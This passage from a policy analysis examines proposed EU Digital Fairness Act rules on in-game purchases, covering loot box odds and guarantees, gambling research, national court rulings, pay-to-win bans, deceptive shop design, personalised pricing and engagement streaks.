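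Rounding the odds can hide as much. Some football packs have given the odds of their rarest cards only as "less than 1%". The average cost of getting one would be €278 at 0.9% and €25,000 at 0.01%. Requiring the exact figure, or a minimum number of decimal places, would be an easy way to fix this.

Collecting a complete set takes more boxes than getting one particular item. Suppose each box contains one of ten outfits, each with a 10% chance. The first box always contains a new outfit, but once the player has nine, only one box in ten contains the missing one, so finding it takes ten more boxes on average. The whole set takes an average of about 29 boxes, or €73 at €2.50 a box, compared with €25 for one particular outfit.

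### How a guaranteed reward changes the figures

Many games have what players call a "pity" system, which guarantees the item after a set number of tries. For example, the publisher could keep the 1% chance but guarantee the outfit in the hundredth box to anyone who has not received it by then.

| | No guarantee | Guaranteed by the 100th box |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | €250 | €158 |
| Half of players have the outfit after | 69 boxes (€172.50) | 69 boxes (€172.50) |
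| Cost of a 90% chance | €575 | €250 |
| Highest possible cost | No limit | €250 |

The guarantee removes the very large losses, which cuts the average cost by more than a third, but it doesn't change what the luckier half of players spend. About 37% of players would need the hundredth box, so spending €250 would be common.

The guarantee also affects a player's decision to stop. After opening 80 boxes without winning the outfit, she needs at most 20 more, and 18 on average, whereas without a guarantee she could still expect to need another 100. Her losses do bring a win closer, as gamblers often wrongly believe of other games, so she has a good reason to spend another €45. That reason is stronger if the outfit leaves the shop on Sunday and her count goes back to zero.

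The publisher could also choose which of two honest-looking figures to publish. Each box before the hundredth has a 1% chance of containing the outfit, but the guarantee shortens the average wait to about 63 boxes, so the outfit appears in 1.6% of boxes overall. *Genshin Impact* has published both kinds of figure for its top characters, a base rate of 0.6% and a rate of 1.6% that includes the guarantee at 90 tries. The first top character a player gets may not be the promoted one. If it isn't, the game guarantees the promoted character the next time, so getting it can take up to 180 tries.

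Neither Petrov nor Mobilegamer.biz mentions guarantees when describing Article 15. If the final text required games to disclose the base rate, the number of tries until the guarantee and the highest possible cost in euros, players would have most of what they need to know.

### Whether publishers show the odds and players use them

China has required games to disclose loot box odds since 2017, and Apple has required the same of every app in its store since the end of that year. Leon Xiao, a legal researcher, has measured compliance in several countries, usually by checking the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games.

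*Gaming the system* (2021), by Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, found that 91 of those games contained loot boxes in China and that 95.6% of the 91 disclosed odds. But only 5.5% showed the odds automatically on the purchase page. In the other games that disclosed them, players had to look for a small button or a notice on a website. *What are the odds?* (2023), by the same team, found disclosures in 64% of games with loot boxes in the UK, where Apple required them but the law did not. South Korea made disclosure compulsory in March 2024 and actively monitors compliance. Xiao and Park later found a disclosure rate above 80% there.

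These studies suggest that a law works better than a store's rule, though they cover different years and countries, and one researcher took part in all of them. They also show that the wording matters, since a company could meet a duty to disclose odds "clearly" by putting them on a page three clicks away, unless the law required them beside the price.

A single player can hardly tell whether the published odds are true. In January 2024 South Korea's competition authority fined the publisher Nexon 11.6 billion won, about €8 million, for secretly lowering the odds of popular results from a paid item in *MapleStory* and making some combinations impossible. If the real chance of a prize is 0.5% instead of the advertised 1%, a player who opens 100 boxes has a 61% chance of never getting it instead of 37%, so missing it would feel like ordinary bad luck. To check the odds, an authority would need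 the publisher's records or the results of thousands of players.

There is less evidence on whether seeing the odds changes what people buy. In a survey of 879 players in China, Xiao, Fraser and Newall (2022) found that 84.6% of loot box buyers had seen the odds. Only 19.3% of those who had seen them reported spending less as a result, and that figure is uncertain because people are not very good at judging the reasons for their spending. As with the price labels, no public study appears to have tested the effect in a live game.

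Research on casino games suggests why bare percentages have so little effect. Newall, Walasek and Ludvig (2020) compared two equivalent descriptions of a gambling machine, that it pays out 90% of the money bet and that it keeps 10%. People thought they were less likely to win when they read the second description. Similarly, "1% chance" and "€250 on average" describe the same outfit, but the second is a price, which people know how to use. Article 14 already aims to put prices in euros, so a label giving the average cost of the rarest item would fit the Act's approach.

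### The off switch

An adult could also turn the whole system off, in what Petrov calls a simple way. Turning it off should at least make boxes impossible to buy. The published accounts don't make clear whether it must also remove advertising for them. This may matter more to the people who need the switch most, because someone trying to stop buying card packs doesn't benefit much if the game still advertises a new one every evening.

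How quickly a player could turn loot boxes back on is also an open question. With an ordinary settings menu, a player could turn them off after a bad night and on again ten minutes later. Gambling regulators have faced the same problem. In Britain, people who register with GAMSTOP, the national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, choose a period of at least six months and cannot end it early. For loot boxes, a waiting period of a day or two would make the switch much more useful and only slightly inconvenience a player who turned them off by mistake.

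Adults may also be reluctant to use the switch in the games where people spend most. In a football game where the best footballers come mainly from packs, turning packs off means losing more matches. Loot boxes would also be on by default, so most players would probably leave them on. Article 17 would add a separate off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, so some games could have two off switches in different menus.

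Evans also mentions spending limits on paid loot boxes. Neither Petrov nor Mobilegamer.biz's summary of the leaked draft includes them, so Evans may be loosely describing the off switch. A real limit would be a stronger tool than the off switch. If a player set a maximum of €30 a month while calm, it would still apply when they were tired and losing, and they could enjoy the occasional pack without giving them up entirely.

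### Loot boxes and problem gambling

BEUC calls paid loot boxes a gateway from gaming to gambling. Most of the research behind that claim consists of surveys. People report what they spend on loot boxes and complete a standard questionnaire on gambling problems, with questions such as whether they have bet more than they could afford to lose.

Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Many similar studies followed. Garea, Drummond and colleagues (2021) combined 15 of them in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spicer, Nicklin and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.27. The two teams used many of the same surveys, so the second result is not much of an independent check on the first.

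A correlation of that size is small to moderate. Its square is about 0.07, so gambling problems are associated with roughly 7% of the variation in loot box spending. The other 93% is related to other factors, such as income, the games people play and how much they like them. Loot box spending correlated more strongly with problematic gaming, at 0.40 in the analysis by Spicer and colleagues. Some people who buy many boxes may therefore simply have trouble controlling how much they play.

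The average can be misleading, though, if a few people do most of the buying. Close, Spicer and colleagues (2021) pooled survey data on 7,767 loot box buyers. The top 5% accounted for about half of the spending, and spending rose with gambling problems but not with income. In 2025 the national authorities said that the heaviest spenders may be vulnerable, but they cited no study. The pooled data support their view for loot boxes, although the participants estimated their own spending and had chosen to take part.

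Fewer studies cover minors. Zendle, Meyer and Over (2019) surveyed 1,155 people aged 16 to 18 and found a stronger link between loot box spending and problem gambling than earlier surveys had found in adults. This is relevant to the ban, but the survey included no one under 16. Not every survey has found this link. The survey of 879 Chinese players found no significant relationship, but most forms of gambling are illegal in mainland China, so the sample may have included too few problem gamblers to detect one.

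None of these surveys can show what causes what. Loot boxes might lead people into gambling, or people who already gamble might like loot boxes because they resemble gambling. Impulsive people may also do more of both.

Following the same people over time provides limited evidence on whether loot box spending leads to gambling. In *The gamblers of the future?* (2023), Brooks and Clark surveyed more than 600 gamers aged 18 to 26 twice, six months apart. Among those who did not gamble at the start, people who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have begun gambling by the end. Spending on ordinary in-game items did not predict this in the same way, so the result is less likely to reflect only a habit of spending money in games. But a taste for risk could explain both the loot box purchases and the later gambling, and the study did not include minors.

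Another study points in the opposite direction. Zendle (2019) asked 112 *Heroes of the Storm* players about their spending before and after Blizzard removed paid loot boxes from the game. Problem gamblers reported spending less in the game after the removal, and other players showed no such change. So the random element seems to attract people who already have a gambling problem. The sample was small, and only some of the players were problem gamblers.

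Both explanations may be true, and they support different parts of Article 15. If loot boxes lead young people into gambling, keeping the boxes from minors makes sense. If they mainly take money from people who already have a gambling problem, many of whom are adults, the Act would leave those adults with only the odds and an off switch. No ethics committee would approve the best experiment, which would give some children money to buy loot boxes for years and compare them with other children, so lawmakers will have to decide using roughly the kind of evidence they have now.

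### Gambling law in Belgium, the Netherlands and Austria

According to Osborne Clarke, regulators first approached loot boxes through gambling law, as in Belgium, but European regulators are now considering them under consumer protection instead. The results of using gambling law in Europe help explain the change.

Belgium's Gaming Commission concluded in 2018 that paid loot boxes in several games were illegal gambling, whatever the player's age. Some large companies complied. Electronic Arts stopped selling the paid currency for its football packs in Belgium, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games. But Xiao's *Breaking Ban* (2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022 still made money from random rewards. The comparable figure in the UK, which had no ban, was 77. The two counts come from different years and may not be exactly comparable, but after four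 years the Belgian ban had no visible effect on the highest-grossing mobile games.

Companies that obeyed Belgium's ban lost sales to those that did not, and Belgian players lost access to some games without gaining much protection from the rest. The main weakness was enforcement, because the regulator had a small staff and thousands of new mobile games appear every month. A ban limited to minors would be harder to check than Belgium's, because an inspector would have to look for loot boxes using an account that the publisher believes belongs to a child.

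Courts elsewhere disagreed on whether the boxes are gambling. The Dutch gambling authority imposed penalties of up to €10 million on Electronic Arts over its football packs, but the country's highest administrative court overturned the decision in March 2022. The court treated the packs as part of a football game that depends mainly on skill, not as a separate game of chance. In Austria, a local court ordered a refund for a buyer of the same packs in 2023 because it considered them unlicensed gambling. Other players also sued, and the Austrian Supreme Court later ruled that the packs were not gambling. Make Influence reports that Denmark's regulator judges each game separately by whether players can turn the reward into money.

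A publisher could therefore legally sell a pack in the Netherlands that is illegal in Belgium. Article 15 would avoid this dispute because its test would depend only on whether somebody paid and whether the reward was random, not on whether a footballer has a market value or the match around the pack takes skill. Belgium's wider ban for adults rests on gambling law, and the published accounts of the Act don't explain how the Act would affect that ban.

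### Brazil and the United States

Brazil has the closest existing equivalent to the proposed ban. A law on protecting children online, signed in September 2025 and in force since March 2026, forbids loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use. The second condition makes the law broader than the Act's ban, which covers games "directed at minors". Riot Games responded by raising the minimum age for *League of Legends* in Brazil to 18. Keeping loot boxes and excluding teenagers is one of the outcomes the industry predicts for Europe. It is too early to know how many other games changed, and there appears to be no count like the Belgian one yet.

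In January 2025, the publisher of *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million to settle with the US Federal Trade Commission and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. It also had to disclose the odds and the exchange rates between its currencies, and to let players buy boxes directly with real money. The agency had alleged that the game's several layers of currency misled players about the cost of rare characters, and that the company had collected children's data unlawfully.

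The settlement is milder than Article 15 on age because it sets the limit at 16 and allows parental consent. It is stricter than Article 14 on price, since that article would let publishers sell boxes exclusively for gems as long as they show a value in euros. But the settlement binds only one company and settles no legal question for the others. US states have begun to act separately, and Osborne Clarke notes recent lawsuits against Valve in New York and Washington that rely on gambling law.

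Spain has drafted a national law that would keep minors from certain loot boxes. Spain also asked for EU-level limits in a paper dated 2 June, according to Agence Europe's *Spain wants “clear safeguards” for minors in future Digital Fairness Act*. If the Act takes too long, publishers may face several national bans with different definitions, which would suit them less than a single European ban.

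### Objections to Article 15

Games companies argue that the research does not justify a ban, as they did against the Spanish draft. They are right that nobody has shown that loot boxes cause gambling problems, and a correlation of 0.26 would be weak grounds for banning a product for adults. But restrictions on children usually require less evidence. Most countries bar minors from casinos without first proving that teenage visits cause addiction in adulthood. The argument that a child may not understand how much a 1% chance can cost doesn't depend on gambling research.

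The industry also points to its existing protections, including parental controls and the PEGI 16 rating for games with paid random items. *Paid Random Items* (Steininger, 2026) reports that PEGI began extending this rating to some already released digital games in October. Parental controls and ratings leave the choice to parents, which is an advantage for families that use them. But the British figure of 64% for odds disclosure is a reason for caution about relying on the industry's own rules, because showing the odds is about the cheapest protection a company can offer.

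Another concern is that publishers would change their games worldwide instead of keeping a separate European version. This seems likely for small studios, but large publishers have shown they can vary their shops by country. Electronic Arts, for example, stopped selling one currency in Belgium but kept selling it in France.

BEUC objects that the proposal does not go far enough, and wants paid loot boxes banned for everyone. Its best evidence is that spending is concentrated. If 5% of buyers provide half the money and many of them have gambling problems, it is hard to defend the business by pointing to adults who buy a pack now and then. But a full ban would take a harmless purchase away from the other 95%, and Belgium's experience suggests that many publishers would ignore it unless somebody checked. A compulsory monthly spending limit would be a compromise. Most buyers would never notice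 a limit of €50, but a player who would otherwise buy 200 boxes in a month would have to stop at 20.

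## Purchases that buy progress or an advantage

Article 16 of the leaked draft, as quoted by Mobilegamer.biz, would bar traders from offering minors "pay-to-progress and pay-to-win mechanisms". As with loot boxes, parents could not make an exception. A father could approve gems for his daughter under Article 14, but she could not spend them on a stronger sword or on finishing a building early. If a puzzle game sells only extra moves and lives for gems, she would have nothing to spend them on.

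### How the proposal describes the two practices

According to the Scottish Games Network, the published text covers mechanics that give players an unfair competitive advantage or let them bypass artificial difficulty barriers. Petrov describes a ban on all pay-to-win and pay-to-progress purchases for minors, including paying to bypass such barriers. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, an analysis for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Meineck (2026) interprets the rule as targeting games that deliberately withhold the fun until the player pays.

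None of the three sources quotes the definitions, and their paraphrases differ in scope. If artificial barriers are only one example, as Petrov's "including" suggests, the ban could cover any purchase that speeds up progress. If pay-to-progress covers only artificial barriers, a publisher could defend a purchase by showing that the obstacle is a normal part of the game. Meineck's version seems to require intent, which is harder to prove. The Scottish Games Network says the legal text itself defines the terms poorly, so the full wording may not resolve these differences.

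### Obstacles that players pay to pass

When a game sells a way past an obstacle, it is useful to ask whether the publisher would have designed the obstacle the same way without that sale. Asking whether the obstacle is artificial is less useful, because every obstacle in a game is artificial in the ordinary sense that a designer put it there.

Suppose a puzzle game gives players five lives, and each lost life takes 30 minutes to come back. On level 30, 60% of attempts succeed, so most players pass after one or two. On level 31, only 4% succeed, so a player needs 25 attempts on average. A player who starts with five lives has to wait ten hours for the other 20 lives. After the third failure, the game offers five extra moves for €0.99.

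The low success rate, the limit on lives and the timing of the offer together suggest that the publisher built level 31 to sell extra moves. Difficulty alone would not be suspicious, and some players enjoy a hard level. The design would look more suspicious if the publisher had tested several versions and kept the one that earned the most. An authority could find this out from success rates and test results, which only the publisher has.

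In 2017 Activision obtained a US patent on a system that could encourage purchases by matching a weaker player with an expert who uses a weapon the weaker player might want to buy. Activision said it had not used the system in any game.

### Seven purchases

| Purchase | Would Article 16 cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a building timer | Probably | The publisher sets the wait and sells the way past it |
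| Extra lives in a puzzle game | Probably | They get players past a limit on attempts |
| Stronger weapon in a competitive game | Yes, in most cases | It helps the buyer beat other players |
| Experience booster | Unclear | It speeds up progress but may not bypass a barrier |
| Battle pass | Depends on the rewards | Some contain only outfits, others contain upgrades |
| Paid expansion with new levels | Probably not | The player pays for new content |
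| Cosmetic outfit | No | It changes only how a character looks |

A publisher could defend building timers as a way to pace the game and make players choose what to build first. That defence is weaker if the game would work just as well without the wait. In 2025 Supercell removed troop training times from *Clash of Clans*, although construction still takes time. Players attack each other's villages in that game, so finishing a cannon early can give them an advantage over an opponent as well as faster progress. In a city-building game without opponents, only the pay-to-progress part of the rule would matter.

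A stronger weapon is the easiest case to classify, but the word "unfair" leaves some room for argument. A publisher might say that the weapon is fair because anyone can earn it in 40 hours of play, but that defence is weak if most matches take place before other players have played that long. A new character in a fighting game is harder to classify because it may be different from the existing characters without being stronger. Players sometimes need weeks to find out whether it is stronger, and the publisher can change its strength after selling it.

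An experience booster doubles the points a player earns for each match. If those points unlock better weapons, the booster resembles a paid weapon. If they unlock only badges, it is hard to identify a competitive advantage or a barrier. Petrov's broader reading would cover the booster in both cases, because the player is paying for faster progress.

A battle pass that contains only outfits should fall outside the rule. But some publishers also let players pay to skip levels of the pass, and a skip buys progress even if it only unlocks another outfit. A publisher might therefore be able to sell a fifteen-year-old the pass but not the skips.

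The term "pay-to-progress" literally covers a **paid expansion**, which gives the player access to new levels, and a free trial that ends after level ten, with the rest of the game costing €20. Banning either for minors would make little sense, since the player knows the price and gets new content for it. The reference to artificial difficulty helps exclude such purchases, because locking a level does not make it difficult. Expansions for online games are a less clear case if they also raise a character's maximum strength, because this puts players without the expansion at a disadvantage.

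Outfits can occasionally help players win. In *Call of Duty: Warzone*, players complained that a nearly black outfit called Roze made its wearers hard to see in dark corners, and the developers changed it in 2021. An authority would probably treat this as a mistake for the publisher to correct, not as a reason to stop selling outfits to minors.

Trade bodies warn that the ban could affect almost any standard in-app purchase or progression boost, according to the Scottish Games Network. That seems exaggerated for outfits and expansions but reasonable for boosters. A list of examples in the final text would especially help small studios, which the Network expects to pay for legal reviews even if their games have no aggressive sales practices.

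### Why mobile games are more exposed

Publishers could replace random outfits with fixed-price ones, but they could not do the same with extra moves or shorter waits, because Article 16 would ban selling these at any price. Selling outfits instead works in a shooter, where other players see them, but less well in a puzzle game that people play alone.

The games that depend most on these purchases are strategy games with timers, role-playing games in which players strengthen a team of characters, and puzzle games with limited lives. The market researcher Sensor Tower estimates that those three genres took more than half of what players spent in mobile games worldwide in 2024. Article 16 would affect a much smaller share, because those genres also sell other things, including loot boxes, and most of the buyers are probably adults.

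Zendle, Meyer and Ballou (2020) examined the most-played games on the PC store Steam between 2010 and 2019. By April 2019, about 71% of players in their data were playing games with loot boxes. The share playing games with pay-to-win purchases had levelled off at around 17% in late 2015. A loot box ban would therefore affect more players of those PC games than a pay-to-win ban.

Todd Green, the president of King, said companies would struggle to tell whether progression mechanics are covered, Mobilegamer.biz reported. King has a direct interest in the answer, because *Candy Crush Saga* sells extra moves. The CPC Network also named King and Supercell in a coordinated action in September 2026 over how they sell in-game currencies. But Green is right that it is still unclear whether several common purchases are covered.

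Publishers might replace some of these sales with advertising. Many puzzle games already give an extra life to anyone who watches a 30-second advertisement, and Article 16 might not count that as paying. If it doesn't, a child stuck on level 31 could watch 20 advertisements instead of waiting ten hours. The advertisements would probably earn less from minors than from adults, because Article 12 would ban profiling-based advertising to players known to be under 18, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

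### When adults and teenagers play together

A studio could remove a purchase only for players it knows are minors. This should not be technically difficult, because games already show different shops in different countries. It would be harder to keep competition fair between a sixteen-year-old who cannot buy upgrades and an adult who can.

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, can illustrate the effect of buying an advantage. Suppose an adult and another player are equally skilled, and the adult buys an upgrade worth 100 rating points. The adult would then win about 64% of their matches, up from 50%.

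Many games match players of similar rating, which hides part of this effect. The adult's rating would rise until stronger opponents brought the win rate back to 50%, and the teenager would also keep winning about half of their matches. But the teenager would rank below an equally skilled adult, which would matter in a league with prizes. A clan that wants to win might also prefer members who can buy upgrades.

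Players who pay nothing already face this disadvantage. Article 16 would put only those teenagers who would otherwise have paid at a new disadvantage, since they could no longer buy the same upgrades as their adult opponents. Minors who bought upgrades before the rule took effect would presumably keep them, so a sixteen-year-old who started early might have an advantage over one who started later.

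Separate matches for minors would solve the problem of unequal purchases, but parents could no longer play against their children. Anyone in the minors' matches would also know that the other players are children, which could attract adults who want to contact them.

A better solution for many competitive games is to give everyone equal equipment in ranked matches. *Guild Wars 2* does this in its structured matches between players, and *Clash Royale* has held tournaments with capped card levels. Adults could still buy upgrades for other parts of the game. The publisher would earn less, though, because some players buy upgrades mainly to win ranked matches.

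In games without opponents, Article 16 would stop the publisher from selling a minor a way past level 31, but none of the published accounts mentions a duty to make the level easier. A publisher that earns most of its money from adults might keep the level as it is, and a fourteen-year-old would have to wait the ten hours. The general ban on manipulative interfaces in Article 10 might help, but an authority would have to argue that a hard level is part of an interface. The publisher could also shorten the waits for minors at little cost, but this would give some adults a reason to register as thirteen-year-olds.

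Removing the purchase for everyone would be the simplest solution. The Scottish Games Network expects large digital stores to apply the strictest rules worldwide, so the removal could also affect players outside Europe.

### Research on pay-to-win

Researchers have studied pay-to-win much less than loot boxes. Two teams have combined the results of many loot box surveys, but apparently no one has done the same for pay-to-win. Steinmetz, Fiedler and colleagues described their study, published online in 2021, as the first empirical work on how pay-to-win gaming relates to gambling. They surveyed 46,136 internet users in Germany and found that people who played pay-to-win games were more likely to gamble. Like most of the loot box surveys, the study can't show whether the gaming leads to gambling or the reverse.

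BEUC claims that pay-to-win, like loot boxes, is a gateway to gambling, but the evidence on loot boxes does not automatically apply to pay-to-win, because buying a sword at a fixed price involves no chance. In the six-month study of young adults, spending on ordinary in-game items did not predict later gambling the way loot box spending did. Many of those items give no advantage, so the study did not directly test pay-to-win, but its result gives BEUC's claim little support.

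Petrovskaya and Zendle (2022) asked 1,104 players to describe purchases they had found unfair, misleading or aggressive. The researchers sorted the answers into eight groups, including pay-to-win and game design meant to drive spending. The study shows that players object to these practices, but not how common they are or how much money people lose. Evers, van de Ven and Weeda (2015) found that players had less respect for people who bought advantages. That could discourage some purchases, though a teenager might hide a purchase from friends.

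No study appears to have measured how much minors spend on progress or advantages, or whether they regret it more than other purchases. Publishers could measure the spending from their own sales records, at least for accounts where the player's age is reliably known. Without such evidence, the case for Article 16 depends mainly on a judgment that companies should not frustrate children to sell them relief. That judgment is a reasonable basis for a law, but it supports a ban on built-in obstacles better than a ban on every experience booster.

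### Adults and the position of Parliament

Meineck objects that vulnerable adults would get no protection from pay-to-win purchases, although Article 13 would protect them from harmful personalised prices. The comparison is fair, but copying Article 13 might protect few players, because it applies only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that a consumer is vulnerable. A publisher rarely knows this unless a player has told its support team about, for example, a gambling disorder.

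In its 2025 consultation, the Commission asked whether players should be able to turn off pay-to-progress and pay-to-win mechanisms, according to Osborne Clarke. Accounts of the proposal mention such a switch for loot boxes and addictive features, but not for these purchases. An adult who spends too much on upgrades would therefore have fewer tools to limit their spending than one who spends too much on loot boxes such as card packs.

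For minors, by contrast, the Commission went further than Parliament had asked. In the final version of its 2025 report on protecting minors, Parliament kept the draft's call for a ban on loot boxes but asked only for "addressing risks" linked to pay-to-progress and pay-to-win, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. Parliament could therefore replace the ban in Article 16 with a milder rule, such as parental approval, without contradicting its report.

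## Manipulative shop design, personalised offers and features that prolong play

The Act's rules on currencies, loot boxes and pay-to-win each concern one kind of purchase, but Articles 10, 12, 13 and 17 would apply to businesses of every kind. In a game, these articles would affect the shop's design, the offers each player gets and the features that bring players back each day.

### Deceptive design in a game shop

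According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10(1) would forbid traders from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms, whereas Article 10 would cover every trader's interface.

A new part of the Act's blacklist would also name ten designs that are unfair in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that they include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Stanciuc adds false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. The summary of Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps',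 leaked draft shows* (2026) also lists free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions, an entry that would matter for games with a monthly pass.

Several of these designs have close equivalents in games:

| Design | Example in a game | Likely treatment under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| False countdown | The timer on an outfit runs out, but the outfit is still on sale | Already on the 2005 blacklist, which the Act would keep |
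| False low stock | "Only 5 left" on a digital hat | New blacklist |
| Pre-ticked add-on | A battle pass comes with ten paid level skips unless the player unticks them | New blacklist |
| Repeated prompts | A starter pack pops up again each time the player closes it | New blacklist |
| Confusing buttons | "Buy" sits where "Preview" was on the last screen | At least the general ban |

A digital hat runs out only if the publisher limits the number of copies. If the publisher stops selling it after 5,000 copies, the claim "only 5 left" is true, so the blacklist would not cover it even though the scarcity is artificial.

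Repeated prompts are harder to define. A publisher that shows a player the same starter pack ten times in an evening is plainly asking them to reconsider, but one that shows a different pack every evening could argue that each is a new offer. The final text would need to specify how long a player's refusal applies and whether it covers one offer or all of them.

In the US case that led to the *Fortnite* refunds, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that confusing buttons could charge players with a single press when they were only waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. An authority relying on Article 10(1) would not have to prove that Epic Games intended this, only that the interface was likely to deceive or manipulate.

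The Commission could add designs to the new list through delegated acts, which let it change parts of a law itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. If games began to show discounts seconds after a lost match, for example, the Commission could ban that without proposing another law. The blog predicts a dispute over whether a list of outright bans is too essential a part of the law to delegate. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist. Under the proposal, the Commission could update the digital designs but not older entries such as the ban on urging children to buy.

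### The Dutch fine over the *Fortnite* shop

In May 2024 the Dutch consumer authority, the ACM, fined Epic Games €1,125,000 for unfair practices aimed at children in *Fortnite*. It objected to advertisements with phrases such as "Get it now" and "Buy now", which it treated as directly urging children to buy. It also found that countdown timers in the shop misled children, because some items stayed on sale after the timer ran out.

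The authority ordered Epic to change the shop as well. Epic then stopped showing Dutch players under 18 items that were on sale for less than 48 hours. This went further than correcting the timers, because a genuine 24-hour sale also pressures children.

Epic disputed the findings and said it would appeal. The decision is one authority's reading of the 2005 directive and does not bind authorities or courts in other member states.

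Authorities could challenge both practices without any new law. This supports Domínguez de Olazábal's point that existing law often forbids deceptive design already, but that such designs have spread while authorities have had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. A blacklist entry makes unfairness easier to prove, though it would have helped the ACM less with the daily shop itself, where the items really did leave on schedule.

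### How a game chooses an offer

A game's servers can record when a player logs in, which level she fails, how long she looks at an outfit and what she buys. Software can use these records to estimate how likely she is to buy something or stop playing, and then choose an offer to show her.

Suppose a publisher can sell the same bundle of gems and a hat for €1.99 or €9.99. These invented figures show how often two players would accept:

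| | Would buy at €1.99 | Would buy at €9.99 | Better price for the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player who has never paid | 12% | 2% | €1.99 (€0.24 on average, against €0.20) |
| Player who buys every week | 20% | 15% | €9.99 (€1.50 on average, against €0.40) |

The publisher earns most by giving the discount to the player who has never paid and charging the loyal customer five times as much, and neither sees the other's price. The publisher can also choose when to make the offer, for instance just after a narrow defeat, when a stronger sword or five extra moves look most useful.

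Personalised offers rely on **profiling**, the legal term for using personal data automatically to assess or predict someone's behaviour. Profiling can benefit players. Someone who has never paid may be offered a cheap bundle, and a publisher can stop showing football packs to someone who never opens them. But because the system uses data on players' behaviour, it may also detect when some of them spend most, such as when they are tired or losing. The publisher can profit from that pattern even if the system doesn't identify the reason for it.

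### What Articles 12 and 13 would stop

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. A game could still show a fourteen-year-old an advertisement for another football game because he is playing one, but it could not use a record of what he plays, buys and watches to select the advertisement.

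It is less certain whether the article would cover a publisher's offers in its own shop. That depends on how it defines advertising, which may be the most important term in the article for games. Under the Digital Services Act, an advertisement is something a platform shows in return for payment. Nobody pays a publisher to promote its own gems, so a pop-up for a gem pack would fall outside a similar definition. Under a wider definition, the publisher could not use a known minor's play history at all to choose offers for them.

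Article 13 would ban personalised pricing that uses profiling "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm", if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. It would not protect the weekly buyer in the table if she is an adult who is not vulnerable, even though she pays €8 more than someone else for the same hat.

The condition about harm is also hard to apply to games, because a low price may do more harm than a high one. A fifteen-year-old who has never paid will probably ignore a €9.99 bundle, but a €1.99 offer might turn him into a paying player. An authority would have to decide whether a discount can cause harm, and would need evidence of what such players went on to spend.

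A publisher could also keep the price the same and vary the contents. If one player gets 500 gems for €4.99 and another gets 800, the price per gem differs, but the publisher might describe the bundles as two products. Varying either the price or the contents is better read as personalised pricing, since otherwise the article would be very easy to avoid. Testing two prices on randomly chosen players differs because random selection uses no profile.

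According to the blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 contains no such ban. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that a Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a lawful business model.

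Adults already have one protection, because since 2022 the Consumer Rights Directive has required online traders to tell consumers when they personalise a price through automated decision-making. With a short notice under the €9.99 bundle, the weekly buyer would at least know that other people may be paying less.

### Streaks, notifications and limited-time events

Article 17 covers features that keep people playing, whether or not they buy anything. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Ströbele Romero also mentions misleading push notifications and reports that the Commission could add more features later.

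A **daily streak** rewards a player for logging in on consecutive days. Suppose a game gives 10 gems a day and 300 on the thirtieth day, and missing a day resets the streak. The game will repair a broken streak for 50 gems. At €4.99 for 500 gems, a player who forgets day 28 can pay about €0.50 to save a reward worth €2.99. Paying makes sense only because the publisher chose to reset the streak after one missed day. Streaks also lead to spending indirectly, because a player who logs in every day sees the shop 30 times a month.

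Notifications reach people who are not playing. "Your lives are full" prompts a player to return to the level they failed, where the game sells extra moves. If a game sends "Your village is under attack!" when nobody is attacking, the message could fall under the blacklist as a fake notification. The message about lives is true, so a player would need the off switch to stop it. Phones already let people silence an app completely, but a switch inside the game could let them block reminders to come back and still receive invitations from friends.

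A limited-time event offers rewards that disappear when it ends. Suppose an outfit costs 10,000 tokens, the event lasts 14 days and an hour of play each day earns 600 tokens. A player who never misses a day finishes with 8,400 tokens. On the last weekend, the shop sells 400 tokens for €1.99, so the missing 1,600 cost €7.96. By then, she has played for 14 hours to earn the outfit and would lose that progress if she didn't pay. She might have ignored the outfit if the shop had offered it for €7.96 on the first day.

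Limited-time events are not among the features that Domínguez de Olazábal and Ströbele Romero list, but they could still come under the general wording, which Stanciuc summarises as covering features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use. If the compulsive use was foreseeable, that wording would apply even if the publisher had only wanted the event to be fun.

It is also unclear what turning off an event would mean. Hiding the timer would not stop the event from ending, and removing the event from one player's game would prevent that player from getting the outfit. Similarly, few players will switch off a streak if doing so also takes away the 300 gems. A publisher could instead give the monthly total to anyone who plays on, for example, 15 days of their choice, which would keep the reward and remove the penalty for a missed day. The final text could require something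 similar by stating that players must not lose rewards by using the switch.

### Children, adults and the KIDS Act

Article 17 would let players of all ages turn off features that prolong play. The KIDS Act would go further and ban these features for children, according to Ströbele Romero. If both proposals became law, a game covered by the KIDS Act could offer adults a daily streak that they could turn off, but could not offer one to a thirteen-year-old.

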